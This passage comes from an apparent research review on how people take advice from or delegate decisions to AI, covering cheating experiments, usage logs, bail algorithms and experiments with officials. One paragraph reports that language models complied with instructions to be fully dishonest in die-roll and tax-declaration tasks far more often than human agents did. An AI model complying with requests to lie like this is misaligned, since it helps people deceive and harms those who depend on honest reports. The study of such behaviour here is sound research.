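|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Wrote a rule for what to report after each roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A participant who cheats by writing rules has to state the lie, for instance by telling the program to report a 6 for every 2. With the dial, she only has to ask for more profit. Köbis and colleagues argue that vague instructions make cheating easier on the conscience because people don't have to spell out the lie.

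The size of the drop depends partly on the scoring. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people who turned it at random would have appeared honest about 14% of the time. But the main findings held when the researchers analysed the reported numbers instead.

In a second study of 801 people, those offered the program could choose to report the rolls themselves instead. About half delegated, whichever way of giving instructions they had. Among those who did, honesty followed almost the same pattern as before. The way of giving instructions therefore seems to have changed what people asked for, but not how many delegated. Measuring only the delegation rate would have missed this effect.

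The form of the instructions also affects who decides. A participant who writes six rules has decided every report, and the program only applies the rules, whereas one who turns the dial leaves the program to decide which rolls to inflate. Similarly, a benefits manager who writes "refuse any claim without a payslip" has decided those claims in advance. If she instead tells a system to reduce spending, she leaves it to decide whose claims to refuse, and can truthfully say that she never told it to refuse anyone in particular.

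*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* cites an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which people who could choose another person to divide money for them tended to pick those who would give the least away.

A human agent can refuse an instruction, however, so delegating to a person gives that person some say in the outcome. In later studies, Köbis and colleagues had people write instructions in ordinary language for a die-roll task and for a task in which they declared income for tax. When the instructions asked for complete dishonesty, human agents followed them about 25% to 40% of the time, although they earned more by complying. Language models followed them about 95% of the time in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, and current ones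 may respond differently.

After both delegating the task and doing it themselves, 74% of participants said they would prefer to do it themselves in future.

### What usage logs can show

Experiments show how people respond to choices that researchers set up. AI companies can study everyday use through their own logs. For its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use its Claude models, Anthropic has an AI model sort conversations by how the user and Claude work together.

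A conversation counts as automation if the user hands over a task with little further discussion, or passes results such as error messages back to Claude until the task is finished. Augmentation covers conversations in which the user refines a piece of work with Claude, asks it to explain something or has it check what she has done. In August 2025, 49% of conversations on Anthropic's chat service were automation and 47% were augmentation. By November 2025, automation had fallen to 45% and augmentation had risen to 52%.

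These categories describe how people interact with Claude, not who forms the judgement. A user who has Claude translate a letter she wrote counts as automating, even though she decided everything it says. A manager who discusses two job candidates with Claude for half an hour and then hires whichever one it recommends counts as augmenting.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) looks at decisions more directly, using about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. It also classified each as a planning decision (what to do, which approach to take or what counts as finished) or an execution decision (such as which files to change or what code to write).

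On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, and Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions. Anthropic concludes that people decide what to build and the agent decides how to build it. The figures exclude sessions that ran without a person. Those sessions make up a substantial share of use, and Claude presumably makes more of the decisions in them.

The study also counted the actions Claude took after each instruction, such as reading a file or running a command. Claude took about 16 actions per instruction when it made most of the planning decisions, and about eight when the user made most of the execution decisions. But it also took more actions for experts in the subject than for novices, 12 per instruction compared with five. An expert may get more work out of one instruction because she knows exactly what to ask for, so many actions per instruction doesn't mean that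 the user has stopped directing the work.

The 70% figure can't show how much of the planning followed the users' own judgement. Suppose a session involves ten planning decisions and the log credits seven to the user, because she stated them. On four of those seven, Claude had recommended the option she chose, and she would have chosen the other one if Claude had recommended that instead. The log credits her with 70% of the decisions, but her own judgement settled only 30% of them. (These figures are invented.)

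A careful classifier might attribute the idea to Claude because Claude suggested it first. But that could also be wrong, because the user may have been about to say the same thing. And if she got the idea from a different chat assistant that morning, the log of this session would not show it.

Logs can also make Claude seem to decide more than it does. A user might write a file of standing instructions on which programming language and testing methods to prefer. When Claude later picks a test without asking, the choice may look like Claude's, although Claude is following a judgement the user made weeks before.

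Better classifiers wouldn't solve this problem. Anthropic reports that its classifiers agree with a stronger model on most sessions, but both use the same transcript, which contains only the recommendation Claude made. Given an ordinary log of the randomised trial, a classifier might well have credited an analyst who typed "use yield per hectare" with a decision that a coin flip had settled.

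## Telling advice-taking from delegation

Randomising the recommendation, as the trial with the analysts did, shows how much the advice changes people's choices. But this method can't distinguish people who weigh the advice from people who hand over the decision, because both may follow good advice every time.

### Two officers with identical records

Suppose a benefits officer reads every file and would rule correctly on 70% of claims by herself. A model recommends the correct ruling on 90%. She can only pay or refuse each claim, and her mistakes are unrelated to the model's. Out of 100 typical claims, both are right on 63, only the model is right on 27, only the officer is right on 7, and both are wrong on 3.

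She and the model disagree on 34 claims, and the model is right on 27 of those, or 79%. If she can't tell which seven it gets wrong, she does best to follow it in every disagreement. Her rulings then match its advice on all 100 claims, although she has weighed the advice each time. A colleague who follows the advice without ever opening a file makes the same rulings. Both are right 90% of the time, and both have an influence effect of 100 points.

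Economists call this an identification problem. Both explanations predict the same data, so researchers can't tell which is right by collecting more data of the same kind. They have to change something that would make the two officers behave differently.

Writing *h* for the officer's accuracy and *a* for the model's, the chance that the model is right when they disagree is

*a*(1 − *h*) / [*a*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *a*)]

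This is above one half whenever the model is more accurate than she is. The table shows what happens if the model gets worse or the officer gets better information.

| Situation | Officer alone | Model | Model right when they disagree | Officer who weighs | Officer who delegates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 70% | 90% | 79% | Follows | Follows |
| Weaker model | 70% | 60% | 39% | Overrides | Follows |
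| Better private information | 95% | 90% | 32% | Overrides | Follows |

In practice, the officer and the model will often make mistakes on the same claims, because both rely on the same payslips. Suppose they are both right on 67 claims instead of 63. They then disagree on only 26, and the model is right on 23 of those, or 88%. The best policy stays the same, because whoever is more accurate overall is still right in most disagreements.

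The overlap in their mistakes matters more when the officer and the model agree. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would be right on 95% of the claims they agree on, but with the overlap they are right on only 91%. An officer who treats the model as an independent second opinion will be too confident. Economists call this correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) includes it in a theoretical model where the value of AI advice depends on what the advice adds to the person's own information.

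The example also assumes that the officer is equally unsure about every claim. Suppose instead that 40 of the 100 files contain proof one way or the other, and that she is guessing on the other 60. On her own, she is still right on 70 claims. But she should now override the model on the four claims where it contradicts proof, and follow it in the 30 disagreements where she was guessing. She is then right on 94 claims, compared with 90 for the colleague who signs everything.

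The careful officer's switch rate, which *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* calls her reliance level, is 30 out of 34, or 88%. An officer who followed the model in a random 30 of the 34 disagreements would have the same reliance level but would be right on only about 88 claims. The paper calls this failure discrimination loss, the loss from not telling apart cases where the AI is the better guide and cases where it isn't. It separates this from the loss caused by following the AI too often or too rarely.

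Well-placed overrides are good evidence that an officer is reading the files. A lack of them is much weaker evidence that she isn't, because the files may have contained nothing that justified an override.

### Six tests

Researchers can look for better evidence in several ways.

| Test | What it can identify | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Vary private information | Whether the officer's own evidence still affects her ruling | She recognises what the information is worth |
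| Vary the model's stated accuracy | Whether she follows good advice more than bad | She believes the figure |
| Plant errors | Whether she checks recommendations | She could spot the errors, and they don't change how she works |
| Record time and documents opened | Whether she looked at the evidence | Looking at evidence means weighing it |
| Ask for a first answer | Where she disagreed and whether she switched | Asking doesn't change her judgement |
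| Offer binding delegation beside advice | Whether she would give up the decision outright | She cares about the decision, not how her choice looks |

Researchers could vary private information by giving officers interview notes, which the model never sees, for a random half of the claims. If the notes are informative enough, an officer who weighs advice will override the model more often on claims with notes, while an officer who delegates won't.

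*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that varied whether professional radiologists saw AI predictions and whether they saw contextual information. The contextual information improved their performance on average, but the AI predictions did not. A test for delegation would compare performance with and without the contextual information among radiologists who saw the AI's prediction, because anyone who had handed over the decision would gain nothing from the context.

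People who do weigh advice can appear to fail this test. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* proposes that people tend to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using the same weight whether or not they have valuable private information. Suppose an officer always goes halfway, so she moves from 30 hours to 45 when the model estimates 60. If payslips then prove that the figure was 20, she averages 20 with 60 and answers 40, which is wrong. Her weight of advice is 0.5 both times, so a researcher who looked only at the weight might conclude that the payslips made no difference. But they lowered her answer by five hours, whereas an officer who delegated would have stayed at 60.

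Varying the model's stated accuracy is easier, because researchers only have to change one sentence in the instructions. For the stated figures to be true, they need two models, or two sets of claims on which one model performs differently. But an officer may respond to the figure without weighing any individual claim. She might sign everything from a model that is right 90% of the time and ignore one that is right 60% of the time. Her behavior would match the table's prediction for an officer who weighs, even though she delegated every claim to the better model.

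Telling people about a system may also fail to change how much they rely on it. In the age-guessing experiment in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, the weight people gave the AI depended on how accurate they believed it was, but that weight was not clearly different in the treatment labelled "no information" (0.04 higher, standard error 0.03). If stated accuracy has no effect, researchers need to ask what people believe about the system before concluding that those people delegated.

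### When planted errors mislead

A supervisor could test whether the officer checks the model's recommendations by replacing a few with wrong ones and counting how many she catches. This seems like the most direct test, but it works only if she could have recognised the errors. In the first example, the officer is right 70% of the time and can't tell when she is right and the model is wrong. She will accept every planted error, however carefully she reads. A better test would use an error that the file plainly contradicts, such as a recommendation that confuses two claimants.

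Planting errors also makes the advice less accurate. If a supervisor replaces a random tenth of the recommendations with wrong ones, the model's accuracy falls from 90% to 81%, and the careful officer should still follow it. If he replaces a third, its accuracy falls to 60%, and she should start overriding it. The supervisor would then be measuring how she responds to a much less accurate model than the one he wants to learn about.

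A single planted error can change an officer's behaviour if she notices it. People often trust an algorithm less after seeing it fail, so an officer who used to sign automatically might start reading every file. Her supervisor would then record that she caught most of the planted errors, but miss that she had been delegating until she noticed the first one. She might also work out that someone is testing her and look only for the kind of error that supervisors plant. Supervisors can reduce these problems by planting very few errors, giving most weight to the first one each officer meets, and comparing her later work with that of colleagues who received none. In a real office, someone also has to correct each planted error before it affects a claimant.

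The film experiments avoided some of these problems, because participants did not learn whether the AI's answers were wrong. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* argues that participants did not weigh the advice. Advice that conflicts with a person's tentative belief should normally make them less confident and more willing to leave the question blank. Instead, participants with access to AI became more confident and left fewer blanks. This is suggestive, but it is unclear how many participants had a belief for the AI to contradict, because they did not give an answer before seeing the advice.

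### Watching the work and asking first

An office system can record how long an officer spends on a claim and which documents she opens. If she approves a recommendation in three seconds without opening the file, she can't have weighed it against the file. Opening every document is weaker evidence that she did weigh it, because she might open them only because she knows the system records this, or read them all and then defer to the recommendation anyway.

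Low effort can also be sensible. In the first example, the careful officer follows the model whenever its answer differs from hers, so nothing she reads will change her ruling. Once she realises this, she has no reason to keep reading. If she stops, she has moved from taking advice to delegating, and her accuracy stays at 90%.

Recording the quality of decisions as well as the effort is therefore useful. In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) quotes the business professor Ethan Mollick's description of an experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked 181 recruiters to assess 44 job applications. According to Mollick, recruiters with a high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with a low-quality AI or none. If so, the effort they saved would have made a difference to their decisions.

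A first answer shows where the officer and the model disagreed, but not why she switched. Researchers can learn more by also asking how confident she is in her own answer and in the advice. Wolczynski and colleagues, for example, asked participants how confident they were in the AI's recommendation. If an officer says that she is 95% sure of her ruling and that the model is right 90% of the time, but then switches to its answer, she should have kept her own according to those estimates.

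Finally, researchers can let the officer choose, for each claim, whether to rule alone, see the model's recommendation before ruling, or let the model's ruling stand without seeing it. Only the last option is clearly delegation. If she asks for recommendations and then approves them all, researchers still cannot tell whether she is taking advice or delegating. Charging a few pence for each recommendation would help, because she would have reason to pay only if she might depart from it or wanted to look as if she was in charge.

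Her choice may also depend on the type of decision. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* compared consulting an AI with letting it act, and varied whether the task reflected on the participant's identity and whether it affected other people. Earlier work suggested that both factors could make people reluctant to let a machine act. An officer could be just as reluctant to let a model act and still sign whatever it recommended.

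### Disagreeing but complying

An officer may also read the file, conclude that the model is wrong and follow it anyway, because overruling it could get her into trouble. She has weighed the advice, but her ruling doesn't reflect her judgement.

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model this behaviour in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. In their model, a recommendation changes both what a person believes and how bad a mistake is for her. Their main example is a judge who releases a defendant against an algorithm's advice and gets the blame if the defendant commits a crime.

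In the benefits office, let *r* be the cost of refusing a valid claim and *f* the cost of paying a fraudulent one. Let Δ be the extra blame for paying a fraudulent claim when the model recommended refusal. Given such a recommendation, the officer pays only if she thinks the probability of fraud is no higher than

*r* / (*r* + *f* + Δ)

Suppose *r* and *f* are both 1. Without any extra blame, she pays if the probability of fraud is 50% or less. If Δ is 2, the threshold drops to 25%. Suppose that after considering the file and the recommendation, she puts the probability of fraud at 35%. She refuses the claim even though she thinks it is probably valid.

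The extra cost could come from the institution. Auditors may ask why an officer ignored a warning, while nobody investigates a wrongful refusal unless the claimant appeals. It could also come from the officer's psychology. McLaughlin and Spiess show that the same pattern follows from loss aversion (a tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains) if the officer treats the recommended action as her starting point. If losses count twice as much as gains, Δ equals *f*, and the threshold in the example is one third.

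As Δ rises, officers follow the recommendation more often and use less of their private information. Their decisions can then be worse than if they had received no recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that an algorithm should sometimes give no recommendation when its prediction is uncertain, so that people can use what they know.

In this version of the model, an officer who is certain that a claim is valid will still pay it, because she risks blame only for a mistake. McLaughlin and Spiess also consider a burden that comes with every override, right or wrong, such as having to write a long justification. If that burden is worse for her than a wrongful refusal, she will refuse a claim even when she is certain that it is valid.

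An officer who complies like this is easy to misclassify because her reading times suggest that she weighs the advice, while her rulings suggest that she delegates. She might let a planted error through even if she notices it.

### Changing who gets the blame

To detect compliance, researchers can change the consequences of an override while keeping the officer's information the same. They could tell a random half of officers that an auditor will review every override, and the other half that nobody will. If the algorithm recommends refusing a claim, an officer who puts the probability of fraud at 35% might refuse it in the first group and pay it in the second. An officer who considers only the evidence would pay it in both groups, and one who accepts every recommendation would refuse it in both.

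The threat of an audit might also make officers read more carefully, which would change what they know. Researchers should therefore ask each officer for a private estimate of the probability of fraud. If the estimates are similar in both groups but the rulings differ, the difference comes from the consequences officers face for overruling the algorithm.

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studies a similar natural experiment. Court officials in Kentucky used a scoring tool to rate defendants' risk of missing court or being rearrested as low, moderate or high, and could tell judges the rating. In June 2011, a new law kept the ratings but added a recommendation that judges not require money for the release of defendants rated low or moderate. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

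The recommendation followed directly from the rating, so a judge who already knew the rating learned nothing new from it. Bail decisions should therefore not have changed if recommendations matter only as information, but lenient decisions should have become more common if recommendations also protect judges from blame. Lenient decisions rose by about 50% for low- and moderate-risk defendants, with high-risk defendants as the comparison group.

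Part of that rise may have come from the information in the rating, because the new law also required judges to consider it. Albright estimates that judges were already using the rating in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the remaining cases, she attributes a rise of 30–40% to the recommendation itself in cases near the line between moderate and high risk. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for defendants who faced only misdemeanour charges and had no risk factors. Judges could hardly have learned anything new about these defendants from the rating.

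These results show that recommendations do more than convey predictions, but they don't show that judges were avoiding blame. The recommendation came from the state legislature, and some judges may have followed it because they thought legislators were entitled to set bail policy. That would be closer to obeying an authority in Raz's sense.

Elections change the pressure on judges without changing the algorithm. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before the election. Their release decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and the rate of pretrial misconduct changed little. Fear of blame would explain this, but judges could also have become harsher towards everyone, or had less time to think during a campaign.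 If they had become harsher towards everyone, they should also have detained more defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing.

Social pressure can also make people follow advice less. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants classified images over 50 rounds with help from an AI. One treatment was designed to make participants care how others saw their use of AI. Participants in that treatment followed the AI's advice less, by 4.5 percentage points, and their accuracy fell by 2.7 points, although their pay depended only on accuracy. An officer who worries about looking lazy might therefore overrule a model she thinks is right.

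### The fact-checking experiment

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, varied how confident an AI was about each case and recorded how much effort people made. In the first stage, 1,501 American adults each judged whether 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. Participants saw each statement alongside the probability that it was true, as estimated by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers had calibrated these probabilities, so about 70% of the statements marked 70% were true. Participants could look things up, and they earned 35 cents for each correct answer plus a chance to win $20.

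The researchers then estimated *V*(*x*), the probability that a participant judges a statement correctly after seeing an AI assessment of *x*. Someone who always follows the AI is right with probability *x* when *x* is above one half, and with probability 1 − *x* when it is below. People would have done better to delegate wherever *V*(*x*) is lower than this.

| AI's probability that the statement is true | Accuracy from always following the AI | Participants' accuracy |
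|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

Participants were right 73.5% of the time overall, and would have been right 73.3% of the time if they had always followed the AI. The curve shows that they didn't simply copy it, which those averages alone can't show. They did better than the AI when it was unsure, and worse when its assessment was below 33% or above 69%. When the AI was confident, they gave its assessment too little weight.

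They also put in less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement the AI rated as certainly true than on one it gave a 50% chance of being true. In the second stage, people who saw the AI's assessments were less likely to look things up than people who didn't, and they spent less time on each statement, with each measure of effort about 9–11% lower. This had only a small effect on the quality of their own evidence, so most of the effort they saved would have made little difference.

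People reduced their effort when the AI was confident but still followed it too little. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this mainly to overconfidence. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29% were true. They estimate that participants' accuracy would have risen by 1.7 percentage points if they had judged the strength of their own evidence correctly. Correcting how they used the AI's assessment would have added only 0.1 points.

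Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight people gave each source, where 1 is ideal if the sources are independent. By that standard, the fact-checkers gave their own evidence too much weight (1.6) and the AI slightly too little (0.8). The radiologists gave both too little, with weights of 0.87 for their own evidence and 0.26 for the AI.

Suppose half of all statements are true, an AI estimates an 80% chance that a particular one is true, and a person's own evidence suggests 30%. The ideal combination is 63%, so she should call the statement true. With the fact-checkers' weights she arrives at 44%, and with the radiologists' weights at 41%. She overrides the AI either way, but for different reasons. Telling her more about the AI's accuracy might help if she weighs the evidence as the radiologists did, but if she weighs it as the fact-checkers did, she needs to learn how often she is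 wrong herself.

Like an average weight of advice, *V*(*x*) can hide a mixture of behaviours, which limits its use as a test for delegation. Participants were 79% accurate when the AI's assessment was 81%. A hypothetical group would be just as accurate if 80% of its members copied the AI and the other 20% ignored it and were right 70% of the time. Researchers would need to look at each person's answers to detect such a mixture.

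The researchers also used the curve to predict how accurate other arrangements would be, assuming that accuracy depends only on the probability people see and not on how the system chooses what to show them. They tested these predictions on new participants in the second stage, and the results were within about two percentage points of the predictions. The best arrangement let the AI decide the statements it was confident about and left the rest to people who could see its assessment. Its accuracy was 74.9%, compared with 72.3% when people saw every assessment and made every decision. Hiding the AI's assessment from people in the best arrangement lowered accuracy only slightly, to 74.7%.

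GPT-4o is now an old model, so Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation with GPT-5.6 Sol, which could also search the web. Sol alone was right on 86.4% of a sample of 5,000 statements. The best arrangement with Sol would leave about 14% of the statements to people and would be right 86.7% of the time. With GPT-4o, the best arrangement would leave 45.5% of the same sample to people. If people saw all of Sol's assessments and made every decision themselves, their predicted accuracy is 83.0%. This prediction assumes that people would respond to Sol's assessments as participants responded to GPT-4o's in 2024.

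## Experiments with managers and public officials

Most participants in the experiments described so far were members of the public who answered questions online, and few made decisions about other people for a living. Managers and officials might respond differently to a recommendation because they know more, trust their own judgment more or have more to lose. A few studies have recruited managers and officials, or people who do similar work.

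### Good advice followed by bad advice

Rønning (2026), in *An Experimental Study of AI Decision Support and Human Judgment*, registered a trial to test whether people who lead others at work are more likely to follow misleading advice after receiving helpful advice from an AI.

Participants worked through three invented business cases online, always in the same order. A random half, the treatment group, answered each case, saw AI advice and could then revise their answer. The control group had no AI in the first two cases but followed the treatment group's procedure in the third. Everyone who saw advice on a case read the same fixed text.

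| Case | The trap | The advice | Who saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value a warehouse | The seller hopes for $5.2 million, but recent sales of similar buildings imply $4.44 million | Calculates $4.44 million and warns against relying on the seller's figure | Treatment group |
| Judge a job candidate | He has passed a test that is right 95% of the time, but only 1% of candidates are "elite" | Calculates that he has a 16% chance of being elite | Treatment group |
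| Continue or stop a project | The company has already spent $90 million | Recommends spending $10 million more to finish and launch | Everyone |

The answer in the second case is surprisingly low, at 16%, because elite candidates are so rare. Out of 1,000 candidates, only 10 are elite. On average, 9.5 of them pass, along with 49.5 of the 990 others, so 9.5 of the 59 who pass are elite.

The third case is about sunk costs. The company cannot recover the $90 million it has spent, so that money should not affect its choice. A competitor sells a better and cheaper product, and forecasts suggest that a full launch would lose money overall. The company could also spend $2 million to finish a version for internal use, which would save it $1–2 million over three years. Participants chose between three options. Rønning treats option A as the best supported, B as defensible but weaker, and C, the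 full launch, as the mistake.

In the third case, the AI recommends C and cites the $90 million as a reason to continue. Under the heading "Bias risk", it warns that stopping, which is the better answer, would be loss aversion. The treatment group had already seen two pieces of advice in the same layout, and in both, the "Bias risk" line named a real bias.

The main outcome is the signed change described earlier for ordered options, so a leader who moves from A to C scores +2. A leader who chose C before seeing the advice and kept it scores 0, and so does one who chose A and rejected the advice. The score therefore measures how much the advice changed people's choices and excludes mistakes they made without it.

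Rønning also recorded whether each leader ended at C, how confident the leader was before and after each case, how long she spent reading the advice in the third case, and whether she could recall what it recommended.

This design has one of the better kinds of planted error, because leaders can reject the advice using the case itself, which says the launch will probably lose money. But comparing the groups doesn't show whether leaders weighed the advice or handed over the decision. An advisor that was right twice deserves more trust the third time, so even a careful leader might move further toward its recommendation after good advice. The trial would be more informative if half of each group had received sound advice in the third case. Leaders would then follow both sound and misleading advice more often if earlier help had made them less careful, but only sound advice more often if it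 had made them better at judging the AI's reasoning.

The earlier advice could also have had the opposite effect. Two warnings about bias might have taught the treatment group to look for bias in the third case, so more of them might have started at A and had further to move toward C than the control group. Rønning planned to check for a difference in first answers. Rønning also notes in the registration that the treatment group had more practice at answering, reading advice and revising, so any effect would reflect the whole procedure and not just trust in the AI.

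### The smallest effect that 102 leaders could reveal

Rønning aimed for at least 200 eligible leaders and reached 102, with 53 in the treatment group and 49 in the control group. The registration includes no calculation of how large an effect the trial could detect, but a rough one is possible for the share of leaders who ended at C. With group sizes *n*₁ and *n*₂ and a share *p* who would end there anyway, the smallest difference that a trial has an 80% chance of detecting is about

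2.8 × √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which comes from the usual 5% test for significance, and 0.84, which comes from the 80% chance. If *p* is 50%, groups of 53 and 49 give

2.8 × √[0.25 × (1/53 + 1/49)] = 2.8 × 0.099 = 0.28

or 28 percentage points. Two groups of 100 would have given 20 points. For the trial to have a good chance of finding an effect, earlier advice would have to raise the share ending at C from, say, 36% to 64%.

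A trial of this size could miss smaller effects that matter in practice. If the true effect were 10 points, it would have about a one-in-six chance of detecting it, and raising that chance to 80% would require nearly 800 leaders. A difference must also be at least 19 points to be statistically significant, so a significant result would overstate a true effect of 10 points by a factor of about two.

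The main outcome may be somewhat more sensitive because it distinguishes a move of one step from a move of two. The smallest detectable difference in the average number of steps is about 0.55 standard deviations with 102 leaders and 0.4 with 200. Rønning says that a null result would mean there is insufficient evidence of an effect, which doesn't show that there is no effect.

In late November 2026, the registry listed the trial as completed but showed no paper or public data, so the result was still unknown outside the project.

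### Executives forecast a share price

Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) published the results of a simpler experiment in *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, a *Harvard Business Review* article. They asked managers and executives to forecast the share price of the chip maker Nvidia. The article's abstract gives the number of participants as nearly 300, while Çelebi (2025), in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*, gives it as over 300. Neither breaks the group down by rank.

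According to Çelebi, each participant looked at a chart of Nvidia's recent price and privately forecast the price one month later. The researchers then randomly assigned participants either to discuss the question with colleagues in small groups or to consult ChatGPT without talking to anyone. Afterward, everyone gave a second forecast.

The ChatGPT group raised their forecasts by an average of $5.11, and the discussion group lowered theirs by $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT group's revised forecasts turned out to be less accurate than their original ones, while the discussion group's revised forecasts were more accurate.

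The difference of $7.31 is good evidence that the two kinds of consultation moved forecasts in different directions. It doesn't show how much of the difference ChatGPT caused, because no one made a second forecast without either kind of consultation. For example, if executives tend to raise their forecasts by $2 on reflection alone, ChatGPT added about $3 and discussion subtracted about $4.

The result on accuracy is weaker than one might expect from the number of participants, because all the forecasts were of Nvidia's share price over one month. If the price had risen sharply that month, the optimistic forecasts might have been the accurate ones. To learn whether ChatGPT makes executives worse forecasters, researchers would need forecasts of many shares over many months.

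Other research makes bad luck a less likely explanation. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) found in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* that language models' forecasts extended recent trends in share prices, although returns on individual shares tend to reverse. The forecasts were also too optimistic on average. An executive who asked a model about a share that had risen a lot would therefore probably get a forecast that was too high.

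ChatGPT also made the executives more likely to give forecasts with decimals, which Parra-Moyano and colleagues treat as a sign of overconfidence. The decimals could also come from copying, since an executive who would have said $130 on her own might write down $132.75 if the chatbot gave her that figure. The researchers could test this by comparing each executive's second forecast with the figures in her chat.

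Without such a comparison, we can't distinguish executives who weighed ChatGPT's answer from those who adopted it. Each executive asked her own questions, so there was no single piece of advice from which to calculate a weight. Parra-Moyano and colleagues suggest that executives gave too much authority to detailed, confident answers. They may be right, but an executive who thought about the answers and found them convincing would also have raised her forecast.

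### A school board and a score

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands on a decision that public bodies make. Participants played members of a school board that had hired three teachers for a trial year and could keep only two. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation from a human resources officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted her performance. The researchers told a random half that an algorithm had produced the scores and the other half that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate.

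The score and the evaluation always conflicted. The teacher with the lowest score, a 4, had a positive or mixed evaluation, and a teacher with a 6 or 8 had the negative one. The table shows how many participants followed the score by dismissing the teacher with the 4.

| Study | Participants | Date | Followed the score, "algorithm" label | Followed the score, "consultants" label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
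| 1 | 605 citizens | February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 2 | 904 citizens | March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 3 | 1,345 civil servants | February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc define automation bias as following an algorithm more than an equivalent human expert when other evidence contradicts both. They found no such bias. Citizens showed no significant difference in how often they followed advice labelled as coming from an algorithm or from consultants, and civil servants followed the algorithm less often than they followed the consultants. In every group, more than three quarters of participants dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation.

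The first study also gives a rough idea of how much the score mattered. The researchers randomly gave either the positive or the mixed evaluation to the teacher with the 4, and the other evaluation to the third teacher. If half the participants saw each version, the two teachers had equally good evaluations on average and differed only in their scores. Across both labels, 11.7% of participants dismissed the teacher with the 4 and 9.1% dismissed the third teacher, so the low score raised the risk of dismissal by less than three percentage points.

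This is hard to explain as careful weighing, since participants had read that the scores were 95% accurate. They may have doubted the figure or thought it unfair to dismiss someone because of a number. Few of them can have handed the decision over, because at most about one in nine followed the score, and some of those presumably thought it was the better evidence.

The low rate may not carry over to a real office. Each participant made only one decision, and the contradictory evidence was in the same small table as the score. A benefits officer might have to search a long file for evidence against a recommendation, 40 times a day.

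The second and third studies also tested for selective adherence, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's term for following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. For half the participants, the teacher with the 4 had a Moroccan surname instead of a typical Dutch one. The analysis covered only participants of Dutch descent. In the second study, 12.3% of those who saw the Moroccan surname dismissed that teacher, compared with 8.6% of those who saw the Dutch surname. The difference, roughly a dozen people out of 792, is significant in a one-sided test (*p* = 0.042) but not in a two-sided one (*p* = 0.083).

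Most of the difference arose among participants who thought the score came from consultants (12.9% versus 6.2%) rather than from an algorithm (11.6% versus 10.6%). The study was too small to show that the label mattered, but it provides little evidence of selective adherence to algorithms in particular.

The civil servants, by contrast, dismissed the teacher with the Moroccan name less often (5.0% against 8.3%), a statistically significant difference. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc connect this result to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a risk factor, and officials wrongly accused thousands of families, many with foreign roots, of fraud. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and the survey went out less than three weeks later. A third of the civil servants named the scandal when asked for an example of a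 public body using an algorithm.

The scandal may also explain why the civil servants distrusted the algorithm. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% followed the consultants, a difference that is not significant. But all the civil servants answered after the scandal and all the citizens answered before its peak, so the studies can't separate the effect of being an official from the effect of the news.

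The civil servants belonged to a government-owned survey panel that they had signed up for themselves. They worked for ministries, municipalities, water boards, the police and other public bodies. Of the 3,294 people invited, 41% completed the survey. Nothing suggests that many of them dismissed teachers or other employees as part of their jobs. The citizens were arguably just as similar to the people who make such decisions, because Dutch school boards include parents and other volunteers.

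### Hiring and lending with a biased AI

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, studied people in jobs where discrimination is a particular concern. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany from commercial panels that list members' occupations. Of these professionals, 44% had more than five years' experience and 55% often used decision-support software.

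The applicants were real people, although the jobs and loans were artificial. Earlier, 528 members of the public had added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of an investment's proceeds to return to a lender. Each professional then saw 12 pairs of these applicants and chose one from each pair to "hire" for the sums or "lend" to. Professionals earned more if the applicant they chose did more sums or returned more money.

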